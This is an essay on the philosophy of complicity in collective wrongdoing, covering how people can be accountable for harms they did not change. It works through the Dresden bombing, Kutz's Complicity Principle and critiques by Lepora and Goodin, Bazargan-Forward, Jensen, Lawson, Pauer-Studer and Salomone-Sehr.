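# Complicity in collective wrongdoing without making a causal difference

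## How can someone share responsibility for a harm they did not change?

Complicity is a way of being answerable for a wrong that someone else commits, or that many people commit together. Criminal lawyers know it as aiding and abetting. Philosophers also worry that large wrongs often involve more people than necessary, so a soldier or a clerk can truthfully say that the wrong would have happened without him. An engineer at a company building advanced AI could say the same in advance, about a harm that may never happen. People disagree about whether this excuses them at all.

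The Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945 is a much-used test case. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses it in his book *Complicity* (2000), and Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk on the book, gives the figures. About 1,000 aircraft carried some 8,000 crewmen, and many thousands more people planned the raid and supported it from the ground. The bombs started a firestorm that sucked the oxygen out of the air, so that people suffocated in their shelters. Probably 35,000 civilians died in one night. If 999 bombers had flown instead of 1,000, the same number would have died. Each crewman can therefore say that he made no difference to the outcome and had no control over it.

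Two parts of that description are open to doubt. Kutz holds that the raid was wrong because it did nothing to bring victory closer, but the Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* points out that the city contained military targets and that the raid was much like others the British and Americans flew that winter. If the raid was justified, there was no wrong for the airmen to be complicit in, and a reader who thinks so can substitute another bombing. The claim about 999 bombers is also more of a stipulation than a finding, since nobody knows whether the last aircraft's load killed someone the fire would have missed. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin observe in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that in ordinary bombings, some of the people one pilot kills would usually have survived everyone else's bombs. Dresden is a hard case only if the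 fire would have killed the same people without any one aircraft's load.

### The airman's defence

The airman argues that he is not accountable for the burning of Dresden because the city would have burned just the same without him. Even if this is true, his argument needs the further premise that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it. Kutz calls this premise the Individual Difference Principle. Someone makes a difference to an outcome, in this sense, if it would have been different had they not acted.

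The principle has two parts. The first, on the basis of accountability, is that a person is accountable for a harm only if something he did made a difference to whether it occurred. The second, on the object of accountability, is that he is accountable only for the difference his own act made. Suppose an airman's bombs killed two people who would otherwise have lived. Under this principle, he is accountable for those two deaths, but not for the other deaths or the destruction of the city. If his bombs made no difference, he is not accountable for any of the harm.

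Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses the principle alongside the Control Principle, also found in Kutz, on which people are accountable only for events they have control over. The airman can appeal to both principles because he could not have saved the city by staying behind.

Levine thinks we grow up with these assumptions. They explain why a man who was at home in Iowa that night bears no responsibility for the harm. Anyone who rejects them needs another way to explain how the airman differs from the man in Iowa.

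Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book, identifies a problem with holding people accountable only for effects they individually produce. The gravest harms of modern life come from people acting together, and individuals rarely make a difference to whether those harms occur. On this view, then, no individual is accountable for them. Since groups and institutions consist only of individuals, the view implies that no one is accountable for what we do together.

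As applied to Dresden this goes a little fast, because whoever ordered the raid presumably did make a difference. What the principle yields there is a handful of accountable commanders and 8,000 men who dropped the bombs and have nothing to answer for, which is strange enough. (A commander may also say that another officer would have given the same order.)

Even when everyone made a difference to something, it can be hard to say what each person is responsible for. A collective wrong is done by many people's acts taken together, and no one of them does it alone. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) uses the example of genocide, whose wrongness seems to be something other than the sum of the murders in it. Each killer could therefore be fully responsible for his own victims without anyone being responsible for the genocide.

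### Small effects, imperceptible effects and no effect

People can mean several things by "my part made no difference", and only one of them is the airman's defence. Kutz moves between them when he discusses Dresden, describing a crewman's contribution first as marginal, then as imperceptible, then as making no difference at all.

A very small effect is still an effect, and under the Individual Difference Principle the person who caused it is accountable for it. The effect may also be very small only as a share of the total. Thirty-five thousand deaths divided equally among 8,000 airmen comes to more than four deaths each, and nobody would think it trivial for a man to kill four civilians for no military purpose. If the deaths at Dresden really divided this way, the airman would have no defence under the basis half of the principle. He could object only to being held accountable for all the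 deaths.

"Imperceptible" is more ambiguous, since it can mean either that the victim could not feel the effect or that no investigator could trace it to the person who caused it. It is debatable whether a change nobody can feel is a harm. But a death is never an unnoticeably small effect, so if a particular death in Dresden depended on one crew's bombs, only the link between them was imperceptible. Rescuers digging out a cellar could not have known whose bombs had fed the fire above it. That lack of evidence may be a good reason for a court to hold back, but it does not show that the crew's bombs changed nothing.

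The defence works only if the harm would have been the same in every respect that matters without the airman's act. This happens less often than the phrase "a drop in the ocean" suggests. Many people who use this defence probably had a small effect, or one that nobody can trace, and the Individual Difference Principle does not excuse either kind.

### Too many bombers, or a ready substitute

An act can fail to change an outcome because enough other people are contributing to bring it about anyway. This is called overdetermination. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a four-person firing squad whose bullets reach the victim's heart at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of the marksmen had not fired. The bombing of Dresden, as Kutz describes it, was overdetermined in the same way, with a thousand aircraft taking part.

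An act can also fail to change an outcome because someone else would otherwise do it. This is called replaceability, and the best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a young chemist with a family and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

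George and the airman can both say that refusing would have spared nobody. Their situations differ, though, if we remove each man and hold everyone else's actual actions fixed. Without the airman, the other 999 aircraft still bomb Dresden and the city still burns, whereas George's share of the research does not get done until somebody else gives up other plans to do it.

If George takes the post, his experiments will be among the steps that lead to any weapon the laboratory produces, so he cannot claim that his work had no part in it. He makes a causal contribution, meaning that he is part of the process that produces the outcome, whether or not he makes a difference to it. Whether a superfluous bomb load is a causal contribution in the same sense depends on the test of causation, and philosophers disagree about which test to accept.

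George's excuse also depends on a forecast about another person, while the airman's depends on how fires behave. George's rival might find a better offer, turn out to be lazy, or have second thoughts. But George has a defense that the airman lacks. If the forecast is right, George makes a difference for the better by taking the job, because he slows the research down.

Real cases can mix the two. The 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft, about eight to a bomber. A navigator who reported sick might have kept his own aircraft on the ground, but the firestorm would have happened without it. If the squadron had a spare navigator, he was replaceable as well. Someone who says "it would have happened anyway" could mean either, and it matters which, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A large number of contributors, for example, does not show that anyone would replace one who dropped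 out.

### Whose wrong is it?

In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) describes how Anglo-American law distinguishes principals from accomplices. The principal commits the crime. The accomplice intentionally helps or encourages the principal, and so becomes liable for the principal's crime. Complicity is therefore not a separate offense, as conspiracy is. The moral use of the term is looser, but there too the accomplice is responsible through a connection to the principal's wrong.

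Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, hold that people who literally cooperate in a wrong are more than complicit. They are co-principals, each bearing full responsibility for the outcome and sharing it with the others. On this view, the pilots who bombed Dresden look like co-principals, since dropping the bombs was the wrong, while a mechanic who fuelled the aircraft looks like an accomplice. Most writers who discuss Dresden use "complicity" in a wider sense that covers both the pilots and the mechanic.

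### Blame, liability and a duty to respond

Some of the disagreement about the airman comes from the ambiguity of the word "responsible". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes causal responsibility, as when a faulty gasket is responsible for a breakdown, from what philosophers sometimes call liability responsibility, which is a judgement that a person is liable to blame, to remorse, to making amends and so on. But a person can be liable to one of these without being liable to the others.

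Blaming the airman means judging that he acted badly and is at fault. If he is liable to sanctions, others may punish or penalise him without doing him an injustice. If he has a duty to respond, he must do something himself, such as give the survivors an account of what he did or help to rebuild. As Bazargan-Forward notes, a parent may be vicariously liable for what a child did without having committed any wrong. Someone can also deserve blame for encouraging cruelty even when no court would be entitled to punish him.

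Levine thinks no one should accuse the Dresden airmen of homicide, because individually they did not cause the deaths. Yet he also thinks they have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm, which calls for regret, memory, confession, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. An airman who said that he had not affected the number of deaths, and so did not care what happened, would be morally defective. This is Levine's own interpretation of Kutz. Not everyone will accept his claim about homicide, but it is consistent with his claim that the airmen have a moral connection to the firestorm.

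The main theories identify complicity with different items on this list. Bazargan-Forward treats it as liability to sanctions. Lepora and Goodin treat it as pro tanto blameworthiness, meaning that it counts against the person to some extent but other considerations may outweigh it. On their view, the degree of blameworthiness depends on how bad the principal's wrong was, how far the person was responsible for contributing, how large the contribution was or might have been, and how far the person shared the principal's purpose.

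In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) argues that intentional participation meets a "threshold condition" that makes the participant accountable in some form. The form depends on the relationships between the people concerned, so a survivor and an onlooker may be entitled to different things from the same airman.

The airman's defence therefore has some force against a charge of murder, but very little as a reply to a survivor who asks what he was doing over her city.

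Kutz and Lepora and Goodin all reject making no difference as a general excuse. Kutz gives up the Individual Difference Principle for collective action. He holds his airman accountable for intentionally taking part in the raid, and his replacement principle, as quoted by Pauer-Studer, applies "independently of the actual difference I make". Lepora and Goodin keep the idea of making a difference but apply it before the event, when nobody could be sure how many aircraft would get through. Each pilot's bombs might have mattered, and together the pilots' acts made up the firebombing. The pilot need not have wanted the city destroyed, because Lepora and Goodin count a knowing contribution as enough for moral complicity.

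Kutz's principle seems to apply to a man who takes his place in the formation and means to do his part, even if his aircraft's bomb doors have jammed shut and his presence helps nobody. Lepora and Goodin treat causally inert involvement as something less than complicity, so if he never had any chance of affecting the raid, they would have to call what he did something else.

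## Is intending to take part enough?

In Kutz's theory, the airman whose bomb doors have jammed is complicit because of what he intends. To argue for this, Kutz first explains what it is for people to act together, and then claims that whoever acts together with others is accountable for what they all do.

### Doing one's part

According to Kutz, people act together when each acts on a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does. One's part is the task one ought to perform if the group is to reach its goal. In an example Lawson borrows from the book, two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. The intention to buy cheese belongs to one person, and the pair need not have a mind of its own. But that person intends to buy cheese for *our* picnic, which the two can only have together. Kutz therefore describes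 participatory intentions as ordinary individual intentions whose content is "irreducibly collective".

Other philosophers require more for joint action. Michael Bratman requires each person to intend, among other things, that the other's intention should succeed. In an example that Kutz takes from Margaret Gilbert, two people walking together match their paces and take turns fighting off the brambles. Kutz agrees that walks are like this, but he does not want to require as much of every joint action. Crime syndicates deliberately keep their members ignorant of one another's roles, and under a stricter test those members would escape accountability. He requires only that people's goals overlap, so that at least one possible outcome would satisfy everyone's intention.

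In another of his examples, two partners plan a bank robbery. One recruits a driver, who knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who neglects to check the buyer's police record. By the overlap test, the driver acts together with the partners, since robbing a bank is one way of carrying out a robbery. The dealer only meant to sell a gun, so he took no part, even though the robbery might have been impossible without him.

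In Kutz's terms, each friend is the exclusive author of his own purchase, and both are inclusive authors of the picnic. When intentions overlap in this way, "the will of each [is] manifested in the acts of all" (the book, quoted in Jensen 2018, *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*). A member's purpose connects him to the group's act, whether or not he has any effect. If the wine bottle breaks on the way to the park, the friend who bought it has still taken part in the picnic.

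The Complicity Principle applies this to wrongs and, like the Individual Difference Principle, states both a basis and an object of accountability. The basis for holding a person accountable for what others do is his intentional participation in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. The object is all the harm or wrong they do together, whatever difference he made to it. The man in Iowa is therefore not accountable for Dresden, because he did not intend to take part in the raid. It does not matter that he was too far away to affect it.

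Lawson shows why someone might want the half about the object, using a case in which three attackers stab a man to death. If any two of the wounds would have killed him but one would not, it is hard to call any one attacker's contribution a murder. If instead each wound was enough to kill him, counting each contribution as a separate murder gives us three murders of one man. Under Kutz's principle, there is one killing in both versions, and all three attackers are accountable for it.

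### Working for the pay

One of Kutz's main targets is the excuse "I'm just doing my job." He holds that even an employee who cares only about his wages has an intention about the company's goals, because a person can, in Kutz's sense, intend a collective end without desiring it. The employee earns his salary by doing his part in what the company does, so he intends to do that part as a means to being paid.

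Kutz's example is a company that makes land mines and sells them to Third World countries. He regards its mid-level engineer as a difficult case. The engineer intends to do his part in producing control modules, and in producing whatever the company sells. He does not intend to do his part in "selling land mines for Third World conflicts", let alone to injure civilians. Kutz holds that the engineer's participation still implicates him in the company's goal, though less than the vice-president in charge of sales is implicated. She has to encourage customers to use the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are, so she cannot do her job without identifying with their sale and use. Kutz places people like her at the core of the company's activity and people who merely participate at the periphery.

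A lot depends on how we describe the engineer's work, because someone can intend to make whatever the company sells without intending to make mines. Kutz could reply that the overlap test compares outcomes, however people describe them, and that the engineer is working towards an outcome in which the company sells its product, which is in fact mines. But this reply would also apply to an engineer who sincerely believed that his modules went into traffic lights. Kutz's theory gives little basis for excluding him, because it requires only minimal awareness. On Jensen's reading, it is enough that an intention to participate makes sense of what the person does, even if he never reflects on it.

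An engineer who knows what the modules are for is much more plausibly an accomplice. But that is partly because of his knowledge, and Kutz's principle includes only intention.

### Accountable to whom?

Kutz criticises the retributive model of accountability, which ignores how a wrongdoer stands towards other people, and offers a non-retributive alternative that he thinks fits our actual practices better. On his account, being accountable does not mean deserving a fixed amount of blame, so a survivor and an onlooker may expect different things of the same airman. The survivor might ask him to face her and acknowledge what he took part in, while a historian who reads his memoirs can criticise him but is in no position to forgive him.

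The airman's view of himself may differ from both. As Kutz later remarked, we hold ourselves responsible for many things that others would have no place faulting us for. He mentions hanging one's head and resolving to do better, and notes that others often approach a wrongdoer in sadness as much as in anger.

Directly causing a harm still matters on this view. Levine, replying to a review by the legal philosopher John Gardner, says that Kutz recognises a special accountability for harms a person causes himself, and that complicity adds to this. So if an airman's bombs demonstrably killed the people in one cellar, he is accountable for those deaths because he caused them, and for the harm to the rest of the city as a participant.

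Gilbert doubts that this second layer amounts to much. According to Lawson, she sees two ways to understand the claim that each airman is accountable for the whole raid. It might mean that we could blame any one of them for the destruction of Dresden, which she finds far too harsh, or only that onlookers would be justified in rebuking him for it, which she thinks true but uninformative. Kutz's emphasis on standpoint allows him a position between these two, because the survivor's claim on the airman is stronger than a right to rebuke him but does not treat him as the man who destroyed the city. On this view, however, the Complicity Principle does not itself determine what the airman owes anyone.

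### Harms without a group

Motorists together help to change the climate, but none of them drives in order to do so, and they contribute to no shared goal. Kutz concludes that "individual polluters are not intentional participants in a collective act of pollution". He adds that the harm is too remote from what drivers take themselves to be doing. *Problematic Accountability* (2000), a later chapter of his book, covers such unstructured harms, as well as facilitation, in which someone aids another person's wrong without intending to promote it.

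Lawson thinks the principle itself should cover the motorists. His version keeps Kutz's account of what a person is accountable for, namely what others do, but holds her accountable when she *knowingly contributes* to a harmful outcome of their collective contributions. Lawson argues that responsibility should depend on how a person ought to understand her own agency, and a driver who recognises that emissions add up ought to see her driving as a contribution to the harm. He also argues that our ordinary view of individual responsibility would not assign this harm to anyone. He does not include people who ought to know about the harm but do not, because he would then have to say how far everyone must investigate the hidden consequences of what they do. This exclusion is in tension with his first argument, which is about what people ought to understand.

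The bigger difficulty is the word "contributes". Lawson claims that one car's carbon dioxide does no harm because nearby plants would easily absorb it. This is scientifically doubtful, but if he is right, the driver neither aims at the harm nor adds to it. She knows that many people's driving changes the climate, but so does her neighbour who cycles to work. To explain why only the driver is complicit, Lawson has to point out that her car emits something, and it is hard to see why this matters unless emissions have effects. Kutz did not need causation in the case of Dresden because a shared purpose connected the airmen to the raid. Lawson has given up the shared purpose as well, so he has very little left to distinguish the people who took part. Defenders of a causal condition have made this point against views like his.

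Kutz has since sought a broader basis for complicity. In 2025, he said that he had earlier explained facilitation and acquiescence as "paler versions of the intentional case". He now proposes to complement the theory based on intention with a notion of cooperative behaviour that is not intentional, which he calls "orientation". He applies it to shared responsibility for climate change after the fact and for public health in advance. If people can cooperate without intending to, drivers may be connected by something stronger than knowledge and weaker than a common goal. But orientation will also have to distinguish the driver from the cyclist, and it is unclear whether it can do so without reference to what cars emit.

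### Help that could have mattered

Seven years after the book, Kutz (2007) returned to the question of causation in *Causeless complicity*. He argues that an accomplice need not have contributed causally to the principal's crime. It is enough that his help or encouragement could have contributed. The article is mainly about criminal law, though Kutz says the argument applies with even more force to moral responsibility.

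In a New Zealand case that Kutz discusses, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, by his own account, decided to keep watch outside it without telling them. He arrived after the burglary was over, so the appeal court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice had he come earlier, even if the burglars never learned he was there and he never had reason to warn them.

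In an 1894 Alabama case, the brothers-in-law of a judge named Tally set out to kill a man named Ross. Tally telegraphed an operator and told him not to deliver a message warning Ross. The brothers-in-law killed Ross, and nobody could show that he would have used the warning. The court held that Tally's aid was enough to make him an accomplice if it had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice but thinks the court was wrong to treat his aid as a contribution to the death in any strict causal sense. Tally had closed off one possible escape, which Ross might never have taken.

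In Kutz's account, causation still matters when lawmakers decide what to prohibit. They have good reason to prohibit aiding and encouraging criminals, since this tends to make crime more likely. Once the rule exists, a court can apply it to a particular accomplice without finding that his help had any effect. Kutz applies this reasoning to the US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not protect detainees. Many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused. Kutz compares them to people who help a criminal who already has everything he needs, and holds that the lawyers are liable because their advice could have made a difference.

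Kutz now allows that one might rightly interpret complicity "in terms of possible causation". This looks like a concession, since the Complicity Principle in his book doesn't require that a participant could have made a difference. But the requirement mainly serves to limit criminal punishment, where people need fair warning about which acts will make them liable and the freedom to do everything else. Kutz thinks that causation matters even less to moral responsibility, and that the accomplice's state of mind is what all cases of complicity have in common.

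He does not apply the requirement strictly either. He favours convicting Tally even if a broken wire had stopped his telegram and it could not have helped anyone. He also argues that the lawyers may be liable for abuses committed before they wrote anything, because approving past abuses encourages more of them. So the airman with the jammed bomb doors is not excused under the 2007 article's account. Flying a loaded bomber towards a city is the kind of act that could contribute to burning it down, even if his own aircraft could not have done so that night. Kutz still differs from Lepora and Goodin on this point.

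The article weakens the theory in one respect. Kutz said in the book that a person's part need not be instrumental to the group's goal. It could also be normative, as when an IBM employee wears a dark suit because the company's culture demands it, or expressive, as when someone votes to express membership of a political community. Wearing the right suit may count as participating, but in most cases it is not the kind of act that could help anyone commit a crime. Kutz can still say that the person is morally accountable, but he no longer has the same case for punishment.

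### The sleeping lookout

The most sustained attack on the theory comes from the ethics of war. Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are morally responsible for an unjust threat and are therefore liable to attack, meaning that they have lost their right not to be killed. Seth Lazar objects that many soldiers contribute almost nothing, while many civilians contribute just as much by paying taxes and voting. If a small contribution is enough for liability, armies are permitted to kill large numbers of civilians. Requiring a large contribution would leave so few enemy soldiers liable that no one could fight even a just war permissibly.

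Bazargan-Forward offered participatory intention as a solution in 2013. He argued that an ineffective soldier is liable because he acts on an intention to do his part in the war, whereas the ordinary taxpayer does not. He supported this with a story about a bank robbery. A mastermind recruits five people who know that the plan includes killing the witnesses. One of them, J, is the lookout, though the mastermind would have gone ahead without her. J falls asleep, which makes no difference, and the others kill two witnesses. Bazargan-Forward expects us to agree that someone could permissibly have killed J if that would have saved the two witnesses.

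Jensen agrees about the case but denies that J's intention explains it. The rest of the gang presumably worked with more confidence because they believed they had a lookout, and the mastermind must have had some reason to include one. So J did contribute. To remove this effect, Jensen changes the story so that everyone, including J, knows beforehand that she will be asleep, and her presence encourages nobody. He finds it hard to believe that she is still liable to be killed. He suggests that if we still blame her, it is probably because she could have called the police.

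Jensen treats a firing squad in the same way. Five gang members shoot an innocent prisoner, but through a mix-up one cartridge is a practice round that fires no bullet. The person who fired it still seems liable. Jensen says this is because she expected to help kill the prisoner and posed what anyone would reasonably take to be a threat. If she had known her rifle was harmless, she might as well have been holding a wooden stick. He concludes that participation supports severe liability only when it involves an actual contribution, a failure to prevent the harm, or a threat of harm.

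These revisions remove the participatory intention as well as the causal contribution. A participatory intention is an intention to do one's part, and the lookout's part is to keep watch. If J is certain that she will sleep through the robbery, she can hardly intend to keep watch during it. The woman who knows that her rifle is harmless cannot intend to help kill the prisoner by firing it. Kutz could therefore agree with Jensen about both revised cases and explain them by the missing intention. Jensen could answer that this proves his point, since intending to do one's part involves expecting that it might help. Kutz's position in *Causeless complicity* is probably compatible with that answer.

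Jensen and Kutz still disagree about the original firing squad. The woman with the practice round did not help to kill the prisoner, and Jensen can call her causally responsible only for a threat, if merely apparent threats count. She is certainly guilty of an attempt. Kutz would add that she is accountable for the prisoner's death. Lawson defends this kind of claim with the example of someone who joins a genocide and, despite her best efforts, fails to contribute to the killings. When a lone would-be murderer fails, nobody dies, but here the others carry out what she set out to do with them, and it seems wrong to say that the genocide has nothing to do with her.

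Gilbert doubts that we can blame a person for an event merely because she willed it. Tracy Isaacs is not persuaded either, and points out that nobody can be responsible for participating in a collective action that never takes place. Kutz can accept this, because the group's act has to occur before any member can be accountable for it. But then somebody's causal contribution matters, and Kutz has to explain why a member can be accountable when the contribution was someone else's. He appeals to the shared purpose, which will not satisfy anyone who finds that explanation too weak in the picnic case.

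Jensen's objection is a much bigger problem for Bazargan-Forward than for Kutz. Bazargan-Forward's claim concerns liability to be killed, which is about the most serious consequence complicity could have, whereas Kutz's threshold establishes only some form of accountability. Jensen himself allows that a mild negative attitude may be fitting towards people who merely express support for a wrong.

Bazargan-Forward further replies that liability depends on how central a person's role is. A soldier's role is designed to contribute far more than a taxpayer's, as the cost of training him indicates. Jensen answers that training matters only as a sign of how effective someone is likely to be. If everyone knows that J will sleep, it makes no difference whether the gang spent millions or a few dollars on training her.

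### The shipping clerk

The theory may also hold too many people accountable. Isaacs observes that anyone with a participatory intention meets the same condition for inclusive accountability, so a clerk who posts land mines seems to be accountable for the same thing as the executive who decided to sell them. Kutz distinguishes executive intentions, which are about the whole outcome and direct what others do, from subsidiary intentions, which are about achieving part of it. But Lawson complains that Kutz leaves it unclear how this distinction affects anyone's degree of responsibility.

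Lawson argues that people are responsible to the degree that their work commits them to the collective outcome. The vice-president's job requires her to aim at selling mines and to check whether she has succeeded. The engineer has to make sure that the mines destroy things. The clerk only has to make sure that packages arrive in good order. Comparing their causal contributions would not produce this ranking, because the mines need shipping as much as sales to reach the customer. The clerk might work twelve-hour shifts while the vice-president comes in occasionally to make decisions, and the vice-president would still be more responsible. Lawson considers causal contribution only afterwards, to compare people within the same kind of role.

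He also distinguishes being implicated in a wrong from being blameworthy all things considered. A clerk with a family to support and no other job in prospect is almost certainly justified in staying, because such a remote connection to the wrong needs little justification. The theory is therefore less demanding than it first appears, since there is often little reason to blame the minor functionaries it implicates.

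The ranking is plausible, but Lawson's explanation of it relies more on the jobs than on the people who do them. He says that two engineers in the same post make the same kind of contribution because the work gives their intentions roughly the same structure. One may admire the company while the other despises it. If they are equally complicit, their position is mostly what connects them to the wrong, and it is less clear why Kutz needs to look for the collective goal in each engineer's own intentions.

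## Could authority, role, plan or silence tie a person to a group's wrong?

Something other than an employee's intentions, such as her job, may tie her to what her company does. Four philosophers have proposed such ties. Their accounts don't rely on causation either, so they can apply to people who made no difference.

One case helps to compare them. A clerk runs the payroll at a metal-plating firm whose drivers tip drums of toxic waste into a river at night. She pays everyone from the drivers to the canteen staff, and each month she enters a supplement for the drivers' night trips. She never goes near the river, and the firm could replace her within a week. Kutz would probably put her at the periphery of the firm's activity, close to the clerk who posts the land mines. But she is a harder case for him, because the firm sells plated metal and dumps waste only to save money. Someone can intend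 to do her part in a plating business without intending anything about its waste.

### Acting on someone's behalf

Bazargan-Forward thinks most of what lawyers call complicity needs no special theory. Suppose a man who wants his enemy dead asks a friend to kill the enemy, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the friend will do it. Or suppose he builds a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. If the enemy dies, the man is liable on the same basis either way, because he culpably caused the death. Bazargan-Forward looks for a further basis only where a person seems not to have caused the death, as when someone makes one of many superfluous donations to a fund for hiring a hitman.

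He finds it in what lawyers call agency, where one person acts on another's behalf. In his Yard Cleaning case, a disabled woman asks an acquaintance to clean her front yard as a favour, and the acquaintance agrees. While out on an errand, the acquaintance drives past an untidy yard, hates the sight of it and cleans it up, not knowing that it is the yard she agreed to clean. While cleaning, she recklessly damages some of the neighbours' prized orchids.

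Bazargan-Forward concludes that the woman who asked for the favour is liable to make good the damage, because she made the acquaintance her agent and the acquaintance then did what she had authorised. On his view, it does not matter how the acquaintance came to do it, so she is liable even though her request did not cause the cleaning. The orchids would have survived if she had had no yard, but owning it does not by itself make her liable, since she would owe nothing if she had never asked for help.

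One worry is that this makes agency too easy to create, especially as Bazargan-Forward thinks that accepting someone's promise can be enough. He replies that agency comes in degrees, and gives an incomplete list of three things that strengthen it. The first is how the parties see their relationship, which is strongest when both think of one as acting for the other. The second is what is at stake, so a bodyguard is more fully someone's agent than a gardener is. The third is how firm the agreement is, so a contract checked by a lawyer and witnessed by a notary counts for more than an informal understanding. The stronger the relationship, the more severely the person who gave the authority may be sanctioned for a given harm, and the more of the agent's acts she has to answer for. If the acquaintance had somehow killed the neighbours' child, the woman would bear little or no liability, because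 cleaning a yard is trivial and because she could not have foreseen the killing.

Bazargan-Forward's account includes people who authorise something but take no part in carrying it out. Kutz could treat a request as the asker's part in a joint plan, but the acquaintance was not carrying out any joint plan when she stopped at the yard. Bazargan-Forward's account excludes uninvited helpers. In the case Guardian Devil, a woman with a grudge against a bank sees robbers at work inside and delays a passing patrol car by pretending to need help. The robbers do not know she exists, so they are not acting for her, and Bazargan-Forward holds her liable only as a cause of the robbery. Unlike Kutz, he apparently could not count Larkin as an accomplice even if Larkin had arrived in time to keep watch, because an uninvited, unneeded lookout neither authorises nor causes anything.

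Much depends on the verdict about the orchids, which is not obvious. Many people would say the acquaintance should pay the whole bill, since she was careless while acting on a whim of her own. Even someone who thinks the woman should pay might see this as a fair way to settle a small debt between neighbours, and that judgment gives little support for holding a donor liable for murder.

Authority does little to tie the payroll clerk to the dumping, because she acts for the firm, which does not dump waste on her behalf. It ties an owner who told the managers to get rid of the waste cheaply much more closely. But the firm has promised the clerk her wages, and she has accepted. If she knows that it dumps waste in order to afford the payroll, the dumping begins to look like something it does for her, which is absurd. Bazargan-Forward could say that the relationship is weak because neither side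 sees the firm as her agent. But her written contract and her dependence on the money seem to strengthen it, and he leaves open how to weigh these factors.

### A judge in the SS

Pauer-Studer starts from one of Kutz's examples. Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory, where the US Defense Department funds her research on technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that she cannot plausibly sustain this view of herself, given what she does all day. Pauer-Studer thinks some people can sustain it, because they are good at deceiving themselves, and she wants to explain what is wrong with Miriam's claim even when the person who makes it is comfortable with it.

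Pauer-Studer's explanation is that some roles are defined by standards. A basketball player can break a rule and still be a basketball player, but not if he rejects the rules of the game altogether. Similarly, judges sometimes give unjust verdicts, but we assess their work by the standard of justice. Someone who serves an institution that makes justice impossible therefore cannot coherently call himself a judge. In her view, a person is complicit with an institution when he cannot coherently describe his work in the way that would clear him.

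Her main case is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts who investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded an SS court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. None of this came close to endangering the extermination programme. Himmler allowed the most prominent trial because it would deter camp commandants from corruption. After the war, Morgen complained to an American interrogator that he should not be in prison, since he had investigated war crimes just as the Americans were doing.

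Pauer-Studer argues that Morgen had no participatory intention towards the worst crimes of the SS, which shocked him. Kutz might reply that Morgen did intend to do his part in the SS courts, but that intention alone explains little about how he was connected to the killing. Pauer-Studer finds the connection in his claim to have been an ordinary judge under the rule of law. By his own account, Hitler's orders had the force of law and no court could try Hitler, so Morgen knew enough to see that his claim was incoherent. She uses this to answer the objection that only an outsider who adds up the consequences of his work could see his complicity.

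She rejects the simpler principle that everyone whose professional role is defined by an organisation is complicit in what it does. That principle would make even people who discover the organisation's crimes and stay to subvert it complicit.

Pauer-Studer's account has trouble with accomplices who have no flattering story to tell about themselves. Himmler thought of an SS judge as a kind of political fighter. A judge who cheerfully agreed would have described his work more coherently than Morgen did, and would surely have been at least as complicit. Pauer-Studer can reply that this judge has no exonerating description of himself either, but to apply that test we must already know which descriptions exonerate people. The incoherence therefore looks more like evidence of complicity than like what makes someone complicit. Her claim that people who act within a practice confirm its standards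 may be a better explanation, since it covers the enthusiastic judge as well as Morgen.

The clerk can coherently describe her job as paying people the right amount on the right day, because she can do that even if the firm dumps waste. An environmental officer at the same firm would be in a position more like Morgen's, because nobody can protect a river on behalf of a firm that is secretly poisoning it. Pauer-Studer's verdict on Miriam makes it hard to draw the line between these two cases, though that seems a sensible place for it. She holds that Miriam cannot call herself just a researcher, because producing weapons has a different aim from decent scientific research. If a difference of aims is enough, then the clerk cannot call herself just a payroll clerk, and the same applies to the cook in the canteen.

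### Dancers who share no intention

In *How to be minimalist about shared agency* (2023), Jules Salomone-Sehr, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that people can act together without sharing an intention. The paper's example is a ballet company of narcissists who work for an authoritarian choreographer. Each dancer intends only to stick to his own steps, and would gladly perform alone if the others didn't turn up. They are still performing a ballet together. Their movements fit a single plan because the choreographer designed it and gave out the parts.

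According to Salomone-Sehr, people act together when their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps to explain why they all conform. It can do so through a shared intention, a central planner, or a roughly Darwinian process that selects certain patterns of activity. This account excludes people whose efforts merely add up. Two strangers who happen to collect plastic bottles from a beach on the same day are not cleaning it together in this sense, and coffee drinkers do not act together when their combined habit strains the water supply where coffee grows.

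Salomone-Sehr (2024), in the talk *Complicity: A Minimalist Account for Our Maximally Messy Social World*, applied the idea to wrongdoing. On this account, complicity is roughly taking part with others in carrying out a wrongful plan. The participant need not be aware that he is doing this. Salomone-Sehr finds support for this in command responsibility, a legal doctrine that allows for complicity through negligence. The participant also need not contribute causally to the wrong, and he may be blameless, for instance if he has a good excuse for not knowing.

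Salomone-Sehr's account gives a clearer answer than Kutz's about the engineer who thinks his land-mine modules go into traffic lights, because Salomone-Sehr can call him complicit but not blameworthy. Neither account covers motorists, though Salomone-Sehr's would if someone could show that a plan explains their driving.

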